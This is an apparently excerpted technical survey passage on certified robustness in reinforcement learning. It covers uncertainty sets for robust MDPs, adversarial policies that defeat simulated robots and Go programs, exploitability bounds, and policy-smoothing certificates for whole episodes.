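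A car of unknown mass raises the same problem. Suppose the mass is between 1,000 and 1,500 kg, and the car accelerates from rest with a force of 3,000 newtons for five seconds, then brakes with the same force for five seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a 1,000 kg car reaches 15 m/s and a 1,500 kg car reaches 10 m/s, and both end at rest. Under rectangularity, the car can have a mass of 1,000 kg while it accelerates and 1,500 kg while it brakes, so it is still moving at 5 m/s after braking.

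The guarantee remains valid because the rectangular set includes every case where the mass is constant, but it is too pessimistic, by an amount that depends on the task. In the emergency stop, low friction is the worst case at every step, so allowing friction to vary does not make the guarantee more pessimistic.

Iyengar distinguishes a dynamic adversary, who can choose a new distribution at every visit to the same state and action, from a static one, who has to keep the first choice. He proves that both can do equal damage to a stationary policy, which follows the same rule at every step. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) builds on this result. Iyengar's result removes the problems with rectangularity only for repeated visits to the same state and action, although he writes that they disappear for stationary policies. Accelerating and braking are different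 actions, so even a static adversary can give the car one mass when it accelerates and another when it brakes.

The equivalence also fails once the agent can remember. Iyengar notes that the best policy against fixed dynamics is generally not stationary, since the agent can learn from what has happened. For example, a driver who feels the wheels slip at the first bend can slow down before the next. Grand-Clément points out, though, that policies that depend on the whole history can be difficult to store and deploy.

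Too much pessimism can make a robust policy useless. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small grid world with one rewarding goal and several penalised squares. With a fairly large rectangular set, the robust policy avoided the path to the goal. When they limited the adversary's choices so that, roughly, 30% of the gap between the normal and worst-case returns remained achievable, the agent reached the goal.

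### Coupled uncertainty sets

Researchers have tried to link the worst-case transition probabilities to one another while keeping the dynamic-programming recursion. Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard when these links are arbitrary, so an efficient method for that case is unlikely to exist.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) assumes that only a few states deviate from the expected dynamics. Suppose a road has at most three icy patches and the car never passes the same place twice. For a fixed policy, the recursion works again if the algorithm stores the worst future for each state and each number of patches still to come, which means four values per state instead of one.

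Their 2016 paper generalises this to k-rectangular sets, which Liang and colleagues describe as defined by how many forms nature's remaining options can take, given its choices so far. The road example has four forms, for three, two, one or no remaining patches.

Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), instead let all transition probabilities depend on a few shared factors:

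P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) · wᵢ(s′).

The weights uᵢ are known, and nature chooses the factors wᵢ, which are distributions over next states. If a factor has weight 0.7 in one state and 0.4 in another, changing it shifts the transition probabilities of both in those proportions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two approaches by linking only some of the states through factors and letting nature choose separately at the others.

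| Uncertainty set | What nature chooses | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | A separate distribution for each state and action | Little harder than the ordinary problem |
| s-rectangular | A separate choice for each state, which may link the actions there | Efficient, but the policy may have to be random |
| k-rectangular | Linked choices whose remaining options take at most k forms | Efficient when k is small |
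| Factor model | A few factors shared by all states, each chosen separately | Efficient, and a deterministic policy is enough |
| General | Any linked choices | Strongly NP-hard |

An unknown constant mass fits neither alternative well. It affects every state, so deviations are not rare. A small number of factors can't easily describe it either, because each factor is a distribution over particular next states, and cars 40 and 30 metres from an obstacle move to different places.

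For a fixed policy, an engineer can calculate the return at many possible masses using ordinary policy evaluation. This does not prove what the return is at the masses in between, and finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a fixed one. Schott and colleagues note that searching for the worst physical parameters avoids the pessimism of rectangular uncertainty sets but makes the worst case difficult to identify.

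### Does robustness transfer?

Even in a system with one variable, a policy that is more robust to false readings can be less robust to changed dynamics. For the earlier system x′ = 1.05x + u with the policy u = −kx, the table compares reading errors of up to 0.1 with pushes of up to 0.05 added to x at every step. The last column shows how large the growth factor, normally 1.05, can become before the closed loop is unstable.

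| Gain k | Largest action change from a false reading | Limit of drift from false readings | Limit of drift from pushes | Growth factor must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |

Reducing the gain from 0.5 to 0.06 tightens the certificate, as before, but lets pushes move the state 45 times as far. At a gain of 0, they can move it without limit. A gain of 1.8 tolerates by far the largest growth factor but has the largest drift from false readings. The gain of 0.5 does well against both kinds of error because its closed loop quickly removes deviations, whatever their cause.

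Recent papers mostly argue about whether robustness to false observations transfers to changed dynamics instead of testing it. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) calls certified and input-robust methods orthogonal to uncertainty about the dynamics, but this is a remark about related work, not an experimental result. Schott and colleagues define attacks on both observations and dynamics, but test only the observation attacks and leave the dynamics attacks to future work.

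They trained HalfCheetah agents against observation attacks of one fixed size, and the resulting robustness did not transfer well to much smaller or larger attacks. This is a reason not to assume that it would transfer to a change in the robot's mass, which is a different kind of disturbance.

Liang and colleagues came closer to testing changed dynamics by replacing up to 20% of the agent's actions with random noise, which they say resembles a change in a robot's weight or a sudden external force. GRAD agents did better than agents trained specifically for disturbed actions, but those GRAD agents had trained against attacks on actions, not observations. The test also cannot reproduce an effect like the sideways gust, because a random action leads only to states that some action could reach under the normal dynamics.

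The most favourable evidence comes from 2018, when Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents with observation attacks and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, evaluated them mainly under changes to the environment. They reported greater robustness to changed physical parameters on cartpole, Mountain Car, Hopper and HalfCheetah. This may be because the attacks forced the agents into unusual states, where they learned to recover. If so, the benefit came from practice at recovery, which a certificate doesn't measure.

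Researchers could test this directly by training some agents for robustness to false observations, some for robustness to changed dynamics and some for neither, then selecting agents with similar returns under normal conditions. They would count each agent's falls across a range of body masses and friction coefficients, and separately under false observations. Computing the same agents' certified radii would show whether agents with larger radii fall less often when only the dynamics change.

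## Why do certificates not cover an opponent who acts within the rules?

For a fixed policy, the other drivers on a road are part of the dynamics, so a driver who changes behaviour changes the transition kernel. Unlike an icy road, a driver can also look for the policy's weaknesses. Someone who wants a self-driving car to crash can drive in a way that the policy handles badly, without needing access to the car's sensors.

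### An attack with no observation error

Let bₜ be the opponent's action at step t, so that sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ). The agent under attack, called the victim, sees the true state at every step, so the observation error ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖ is always zero. An action-invariance certificate guarantees that π(ŝₜ) = π(sₜ), but when ŝₜ = sₜ this is true of every policy, including one that loses to the opponent.

The induction over a whole episode doesn't help either. It compares a clean run and an attacked run that share the same random events, including the moves of other drivers. If the opponent brakes where an ordinary driver would not, the two runs reach different states even though the victim took the same action in both.

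A certificate of robustness to false observations doesn't show how easily an opponent can beat a policy within the rules. In rock, paper, scissors, a policy that always plays rock ignores its observations, so it has an action-invariance certificate with an infinite radius in every state. An opponent who always plays paper still beats it every time. A policy that picks each move with probability 1/3 also ignores its observations, so it is just as robust to false ones, but no opponent can do better than break even against it on average.

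### Simulated robot contests

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that a trained opponent can find such weaknesses in much more complex policies. The experiments used four two-player contests in the MuJoCo simulator: a football penalty, sumo wrestling between human-shaped robots, sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The victim policies came from earlier research, where they had learned by self-play, practising against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps.

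Gleave and colleagues froze the victims, as developers of safety-critical systems usually do after validation, and trained a new opponent for each one, rewarded only for beating it. The opponents could observe their victims' actions but not the internals of their networks. They trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training.

In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It never stood up but collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo, a robot that falls loses immediately, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, kneeling opponents won only 62% and 45% of episodes, fewer than normal opponents won.

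To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from it by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker hidden from the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker hurts the runner, as expected, but hiding the new one lets the runner win 99% of episodes. The new blocker must therefore win through what the runner sees and not by getting in its way. The fixed position the runner sees instead is a false observation, and usually a very inaccurate one, yet the runner wins with it and loses when it sees the new blocker's true position.

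The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity during contests with a normal opponent. They then used the model to measure how probable the activity was against other opponents. It was least probable against the new opponents. It was almost as improbable against an opponent that moved at random, but that opponent won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't defeat these victims. A monitor for unusual network activity might detect the attack, but it would also flag harmless opponents.

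The attack was much less effective in the four-legged version of sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes only 15 numbers from the opponent's joints, compared with 24 in the human-shaped version. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against a normal one. When retraining included both kinds of opponent, the normal blocker won 57% of episodes, about nine percentage points more than before. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on each retrained runner and found other blockers that won at least as often as the first, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining therefore did not make the runner hard to beat, though it seems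 to have removed the weakness to confusing postures, since these later blockers had to make physical contact.

### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. The board game Go is a stricter test because the best programs are far stronger than any human. The program also receives the exact board position, so there are no observation errors.

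Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo can search possible continuations before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how many it explores. The first opponent, trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into ending the game too early. The same opponent lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a simple rule about when it may pass.

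Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the modified program. This opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

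The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, and often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. The weakness does not depend on one opponent's exact moves, since a human expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

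From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new opponents against every defended program, and all the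 opponents in the table won by capturing rings of stones.

| Program | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the program's | Opponent's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 10% | 97% | – |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
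| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

The shares include the compute for any earlier network that an opponent started from. This explains the 467%, because the vision transformer had relatively little training and its opponent started from the one that beat the original KataGo. The additional training took less compute than training the transformer itself. (Wang and colleagues give 14% instead of 10% for the first row because they use a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

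The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the opponents from earlier rounds, and a new opponent trained with 5% of its compute won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defences also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the defended program lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo network. Training on ring positions left other weaknesses too. One opponent won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network with a strategy that did not involve rings.

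Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. They report that a network combining both designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), is more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

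### Would certificates for more states help?

Certifying every state that an opponent could bring about would not solve the problem, because it would still prove only that the policy's actions are stable, not that they are good. For example, a policy that always plays rock already meets this standard and still loses to paper.

In Go, such certificates would guarantee almost nothing. If a program represents the board as a list of zeros and ones, two different boards differ by 1 in at least one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1 around one board contains no other legal board. KataGo could have a certificate at each of the roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions and still lose its ring of stones in the same way.

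A larger certified radius can make the policy worse. If a certificate covered every posture the blocker could adopt, the runner would have to take the same action whatever the blocker did, like the runner that could not see the blocker. That runner beat the specially trained blocker but lost 78% of episodes to a normal one.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, likewise rule out randomized smoothing as a defence, because the attacker they consider doesn't perturb anything.

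A safe-action certificate can cover opponents if its definition includes them. From every state in the safe set V, the agent must then have an action that keeps it in V whatever the opponent does next. This guarantees that the agent can stay in V, but calculating V requires a limit on what the opponent can do.

### Does training against opponents give a guarantee?

Training against strong opponents often improves measured robustness. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining victims in the same MuJoCo contests made them substantially more resilient, even against opponents produced by other methods. But such tests can't replace a bound, as the Go results show, because KataGo did well against every opponent in its training and still lost to a newly trained one.

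Retraining the agent and its opponent in turn is not guaranteed to produce a robust policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent plays rock, its opponent learns paper, so the agent learns scissors. The opponent then learns rock, the agent learns paper, and the opponent learns scissors, which brings the agent back to rock. Guo and colleagues show that alternating retraining can fail to converge even in simple games.

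The usual measure of progress, an agent's win rate against its training partner, can hide this problem. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), two agents trained against each other and each kept winning about half of their games, while one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6% within 4,000 episodes.

Game theory offers a better target. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. If the game is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, the equilibrium policy π\* satisfies

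V(π\*, μ) ≥ V(π\*, μ\*) for every opponent policy μ,

where V is the agent's expected return and μ\* is the opponent's equilibrium policy. Anyone who plays π\* is therefore sure of an expected return of at least V(π\*, μ\*), whoever the opponent is. In rock, paper, scissors, π\* is the random policy.

PATROL trains policies towards such an equilibrium, and Guo and colleagues prove that it converges. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so an engineer can't use it to determine how far the policy is from equilibrium when training stops.

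In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove that their training method converges in a limited number of updates. The opponent learns much faster than the agent, so the agent always trains against something close to a worst-case opponent. The proof applies to policies that store separate action probabilities for every state, and the required number of updates grows with the number of states. It doesn't cover their sumo experiments, which use neural networks, though the method produced agents there that were harder to beat than those trained by self-play.

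### Exploitability

What a guarantee has to bound is the policy's exploitability, which is the most that an opponent can gain by playing the best response to it. For a zero-sum game,

exploitability of π = v − min over μ of V(π, μ),

where v is the best expected return that any policy can guarantee against all opponents. In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and the random policy has an exploitability of 0.

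Training an opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If two Go programs each play black half the time, v is a win rate of 50%, so an opponent that wins 97% of games against KataGo puts its exploitability at 47 percentage points or more. If the best opponent anyone has trained wins only 4%, a better one may still exist. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

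Tseng and colleagues face the same difficulty with a related measure, the least compute needed to train an opponent that beats the program. The compute used in a successful attack is an upper bound on this minimum, but failed attacks, however many, can't prove that the minimum is large.

When the victim's policy is fixed, finding the opponent's best response is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Dynamic programming solves it exactly if the game has few states and known rules. Liu and colleagues calculate exact best responses this way in Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. But Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that the calculation has to go through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games such as Go.

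Timbers and colleagues therefore train an opponent that approximates the best response. In small games, its result approaches the exact exploitability. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent beat a copy of the program AlphaZero in 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search, and in 65% when it used 800 visits.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied this kind of test to Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 from later ones. The test can't show whether Solly became less exploitable or its remaining weaknesses became too hard for these fairly small opponent networks to find.

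An upper bound doesn't require finding the best response. Suppose the opponent receives a reward r at each step, and someone proposes a bounded function U such that

U(s) ≥ r + γ · (expected value of U at the next state)

for every state s and every action the opponent could take there. Then no opponent can earn more than U(s₀) from the starting state s₀, however well it plays. Even a neural network could supply U, but someone has to prove the inequality for all states and actions. This again requires a known model of the game and a list of what the opponent can do.

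### Which opponents should a guarantee allow?

Exploitability is less useful in traffic, which is not a zero-sum game. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task like driving. If lorries surround a car and one swerves into it, no policy can prevent the collision. A car with zero exploitability is as safe as its policy can make it, but it could still crash. A guarantee for traffic should therefore state the worst outcome itself and limit which opponents it covers.

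Physical limits are the easiest to justify. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s, the one in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the one behind brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The second car needs a gap of

30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 34 metres.

If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 90 metres. Neither distance helps if another car cuts in five metres ahead and brakes, so the guarantee also needs a rule about how closely others may cut in. On public roads, this rule is an assumption about how other people drive, but a warehouse operator can enforce it by limiting the speed of every machine.

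Another option is to limit how often an attacker controls the other agent. Liu and colleagues assume that at each step the attacker chooses the other agent's action with probability ε, and that the agent otherwise follows its normal policy. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return changes by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000ε. Since no return can exceed 100, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.5%.

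The argument about the first uncertified step gives a tighter bound here, because nothing changes until the attacker first takes control. The expected loss is at most about 33 for ε = 0.5%, but it can reach 92 for ε = 10%, so even occasional control leaves almost no guarantee over a long episode.

In cooperative tasks, one can exclude opponents who act against their own interests. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studies games such as Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen. If training simply rewards a partner for making the agent fail, the partner learns to sabotage the shared task, which teaches the agent little about real partners. The paper limits training to rational partners and reports policies that are more robust to different partners. On a road, the same limit would exclude a driver who wants to cause a crash.

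A limit can also come from data, like the range of braking probabilities estimated earlier from recorded situations. The robust Bellman equation makes the calculation tractable for a moderate number of states. But the recordings are of people who had not yet adapted to the car. If drivers learn that the car always gives way, they may cut in far more often than the limit allows.

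## Can the return of a whole episode be certified without a model?

One can treat the whole episode as a single random experiment instead of proving something about each step. The goal is then to bound how far an attack can lower the probability of an outcome such as "the return was above 100" or "no collision occurred". Kumar and colleagues do this for policies that add noise to their observations. Their method requires running many episodes without an attack, but it doesn't require equations for the environment.

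### Policy smoothing

At every step, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in its observation and acts on the noisy observation. It draws this noise only once per step, so the defence adds almost no computing time while the agent runs, unlike smoothing for per-step certificates.

The attacker has an episode budget B. If eₜ is the perturbation at step t, the limit is

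√(‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

with each perturbation measured in the ℓ2 norm. The attacker can divide this budget between the steps in any way and can react to all earlier states, actions and noise. But it has to choose eₜ before it knows the noise at step t. The guarantee therefore fails against an attacker who can predict the agent's random numbers.

Suppose that some event has probability at least p when the smoothed agent runs without an attack. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget, its probability is still at least

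Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In other words, Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations, and the attack can remove at most B/σ of them. A probability of 97.7% corresponds to two standard deviations. If B equals σ, the attack removes one of them, which leaves 84.1%.

The event can be anything that depends on the episode's states, observations and actions. Kumar and colleagues use events about the reward, but the event can also be that no safety violation occurs. If a car with a smoothed policy completes 99.9% of its drives without a collision, it completes at least 98.2% without one under an attack with B equal to σ. The guarantee holds even if the attack changes individual actions or the policy has memory.

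### The proof

For a classifier, which sees only one input, noise turns the correct input into a Gaussian cloud of possible inputs, and an attack moves the cloud's centre without changing its shape. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, the event that loses the most probability consists of the outcomes whose likelihood the move reduces by the largest factor. Because both clouds are Gaussian with the same shape, the boundary of this event is a plane, and the formula above follows with the length of the move in place of B.

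This argument fails for an episode because the agent's first action can reveal something about its first noise, which the attacker can use to choose the second perturbation. Suppose each observation is a single number, and the attacker raises the second observation if the first noise was positive and lowers it otherwise. Half of the cloud of possible noise pairs then moves up and the other half moves down, so the attacked cloud is no longer a shifted copy of the clean one.

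Kumar and colleagues get around this by working backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Replace a randomising attacker with a deterministic one. A random attacker is a mixture of deterministic attackers, and at least one of them lowers the event's probability by at least as much as the mixture does.
2. Write down how much more or less likely the attack makes each possible episode. Given the same history, the environment and policy respond with the same probabilities whether or not there is an attack, so these probabilities cancel. Only the Gaussian noise terms remain, which is why the proof needs no model.
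3. Fix everything that happened before the last step. The last perturbation is now a fixed vector, so it simply shifts the last noise cloud. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the length of the shift matters, and the worst case uses all the remaining budget.
4. Go back one step and fix the history again. If the attacker spends 3 at this step and has 4 left for the last one, the two shifts together have length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Spending all 5 now gives a shift of the same length and therefore the same worst-case probability.
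5. Repeat this until the whole budget falls on the first step. What remains is a single Gaussian cloud shifted by B, to which the classifier's formula applies.

An attack at the first step is not always the best one against a real agent. In Pong, for example, it would waste the budget while the ball is still far away. But the proof compares the real attack with the worst possible combination of environment, policy and event, where an attack at the first step does as much harm as any other.

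The bound is tight, so nobody can derive a better one from p, B and σ alone. Kumar and colleagues show this with a one-step game. The agent wins if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, which they set so that the agent wins with probability p without an attack. An attacker who raises that number by B reduces the probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). For a particular agent in a particular environment, the true worst case may be much milder than the bound.

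### From a per-step budget to an episode budget

If the error at each of T steps has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the combined error over the whole episode has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√T. For errors of up to 0.1 at each of 200 steps, this bound is B = 1.41. The table shows the guaranteed probability for σ = 1 and errors of up to 0.1 per step.

| Steps | B | p = 0.95 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
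| 10 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.997 | 0.99996 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.991 | 0.9998 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

Even with noise ten times as large as the error at each step, an agent that succeeds in 95% of clean episodes is guaranteed to succeed in at least 59% of 200-step episodes but only 6% of 1,000-step episodes.

The conversion loses nothing in the worst case, even though a budget of 1.41 also allows a single error of 1.41. Suppose the agent's action is its noisy reading, the environment adds up 200 of these actions, and the episode fails if the total exceeds some limit. A constant error of 0.1 raises the total by 20, while the noise gives it a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. The shift is 1.41 standard deviations, which is exactly B/σ. Persistent errors add up faster than random noise, as with the car that drifts out of its lane.

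When the limit applies to each number in the observation separately, the budget grows faster. Cartpole observations have four numbers, so errors of 0.1 in each over 200 steps give B = 2.83. For an image of 84 × 84 pixels, an error of one grey level in each pixel over 250 steps gives B = 5.2. With that budget and σ = 1, an agent that succeeds in 95% of clean episodes would have a guaranteed success rate of only 0.02%.

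In the other direction, an attacker with an episode budget of B can never introduce an error larger than B at any one step, so action-invariance certificates with a radius of B at every step of a clean run would cover this attacker too.

### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues computed certificates at 95% confidence for four tasks, using 10,000 episodes per task. The tasks were cartpole, a single round of Pong (about 100 steps), 250 steps of Freeway, and up to 999 steps of Mountain Car, where the agent's acceleration is continuous.

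On cartpole and Pong, the certified average score of the smoothed agents was higher than the score ordinary agents achieved under attack. The attack used its budget only at steps where changing the action would lower the agent's estimated value by enough. Kumar and colleagues do not claim this result for Freeway or Mountain Car.

Part of the advantage on cartpole may come from comparing against a fragile agent. The ordinary agent used five frames, and Kumar and colleagues found it much more vulnerable than one that used a single frame, probably because it had 20 inputs instead of four. At large perturbations, the certified returns were still higher than the single-frame agent's returns.

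Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents and found that the agents did far better than their certificates guaranteed, but could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player reaches 21 points. The theorem must cover environments where one perturbation affects all later rewards, but losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next round. An attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds to keep lowering the average score, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

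One could instead certify each round separately. With errors of at most 0.1 per step and σ = 1, a round of 100 steps has a budget of 1. If an agent wins each round with at least 95% probability without an attack, it wins each with at least 74% probability under attack, however long the game is. But the 95% must hold from every position in which a round can start, including those an attack on earlier rounds could cause. Sampling games without an attack doesn't establish that it does.

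### Bounds on the average return

A return can take many values, so certifying its average requires more than one event. Kumar and colleagues apply their theorem to the event "the return is at least x" for many thresholds x and add up the results. Suppose an agent always earns at least 0, earns at least 100 in 99% of episodes and earns 200 in 90%. If B equals σ, these probabilities stay at or above 90.8% and 61.1% under attack, so the average return is at least 100 × 0.908 + 100 × 0.611 = 152. Without an attack, the average is at least 189.

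Wu and colleagues also smooth whole episodes, in addition to their per-step certificates. They start from a per-step budget ε and convert it to ε√T. Their bound on the average return subtracts

√(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√T/σ

from the clean average, where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. This removes 80% of the whole range when ε√T equals σ. Beyond 1.25σ, the bound guarantees nothing, even for an agent that is perfect without an attack.

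Their bound on percentiles is much tighter. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√T/σ).

For example, if ε√T equals σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of clean returns. Wu and colleagues prove this for a sequence of perturbations fixed in advance, which excludes adaptive attackers, who react to the noise. Applying the theorem of Kumar and colleagues to the event "the return is at most y" gives the same formula for adaptive attackers.

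In their experiments, some agents had the same score under attack but very different certificates. On Pong, the suitable noise levels for almost all agents were between 0.01 and 0.03, which limits any guarantee to small perturbations. With σ = 0.03 and 10,000 sampled episodes of 200 steps, the percentile method cannot certify a median return even when only one pixel of each observation changes by two grey levels.

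*ReCePS* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by how much it changes the probabilities of whole trajectories. It measures this change with f-divergences, a family of functions that quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. The certificate is the lowest average return under any trajectory distribution that diverges from the clean one by no more than an attack could cause.

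Total variation is the easiest f-divergence to interpret. It is the most by which the probability of any event can change. For an attack with budget B, it is at most 2Φ(B/(2σ)) − 1. With B = 1.41 and σ = 1, this is 0.52, so an event with a probability of 0.95 still has a probability of at least 0.43 under attack. For ℓ2 budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which compares an event's probability under attack with λ times its clean probability. With the best choice of λ, the lower bound is again 0.59.

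Searching over all distributions directly is impossible, but an equivalent problem has only two unknowns. Any values for them give a valid lower bound, so Mu and colleagues can choose the values using 1,000 episodes and then compute the certificate at 99% confidence from 10,000 new ones.

The table compares the methods on a task that the agent either wins or loses, assuming it wins 95% of clean episodes, B = 1.41 and σ = 1.

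| Certificate | Limit on the attack | What it bounds | Certified win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | ℓ2, whole episode | Probability of any event, average return | 0.59 |
| Wu and colleagues, average | ℓ2, each step | Average return | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, percentiles | ℓ2, each step | Percentiles of the return | 0.59 |
| Mu and colleagues, hockey-stick | ℓ2, whole episode | Average return | 0.59 |
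| Mu and colleagues, total variation | ℓ1, whole episode | Average return | 0.43 |

Mu and colleagues report tighter certificates than Kumar and colleagues' at larger budgets, especially on Freeway, though the difference shrank as σ grew. If the distribution of clean returns were known exactly and the thresholds were fine enough, Kumar and colleagues' bound would be the best possible for the average return too, because a one-step game can reach it at all thresholds at once. Any valid improvement must therefore come from avoiding coarse thresholds or handling sampling error better.

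The ℓ1 certificate adds little to the ℓ2 one. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 length of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 length, so the ℓ2 theorem already covers an ℓ1 budget of the same size. ℓ1 is also a poor measure for persistent errors. An error of 0.1 in one reading at each of 200 steps has an ℓ1 length of 20 but an ℓ2 length of 1.41.

A more useful extension covers attackers who change the agent's actions at a limited number of steps. The agent randomises its actions instead of its observations. Suppose it has two actions and swaps the chosen one with probability 10%, after any change by the attacker. Reversing one choice can make a given outcome at most nine times as likely, because an action that had a 10% chance of being taken now has a 90% chance. If 0.1% of episodes fail without an attack, at most 0.9% fail with one reversed choice, 8.1% with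 two and 73% with three.

### Rare disasters

A good average can hide rare disasters. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a certified average of 0.95 allows complete failure in 5% of episodes. Li and colleagues extend the method of Mu and colleagues to a measure that gives bad episodes more weight, the exponential utility

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return and β is negative. For β close to zero, this is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance, so an agent with less predictable returns scores lower.

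The weight given to a disaster depends on β. If an agent earns 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest, its average return is 0.99, but its utility is 0.986 for β = −0.6 and 0.46 for β = −10. Li and colleagues rescale the rewards and then evaluate their agents at β between −0.6 and 0. At those values, their certificates for returns between 0 and 1 would hardly differ from certificates for the average.

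They also assume that the attacker perturbs only the initial state, and Mu and colleagues put the whole budget on the first step "to simplify the analysis". Taken literally, this assumption would exclude almost every attack on an episode, but it is unnecessary for ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets. Total variation and the hockey-stick divergence depend only on how much the probabilities of events can change, and Kumar and colleagues' theorem limits that change for attacks at any step.

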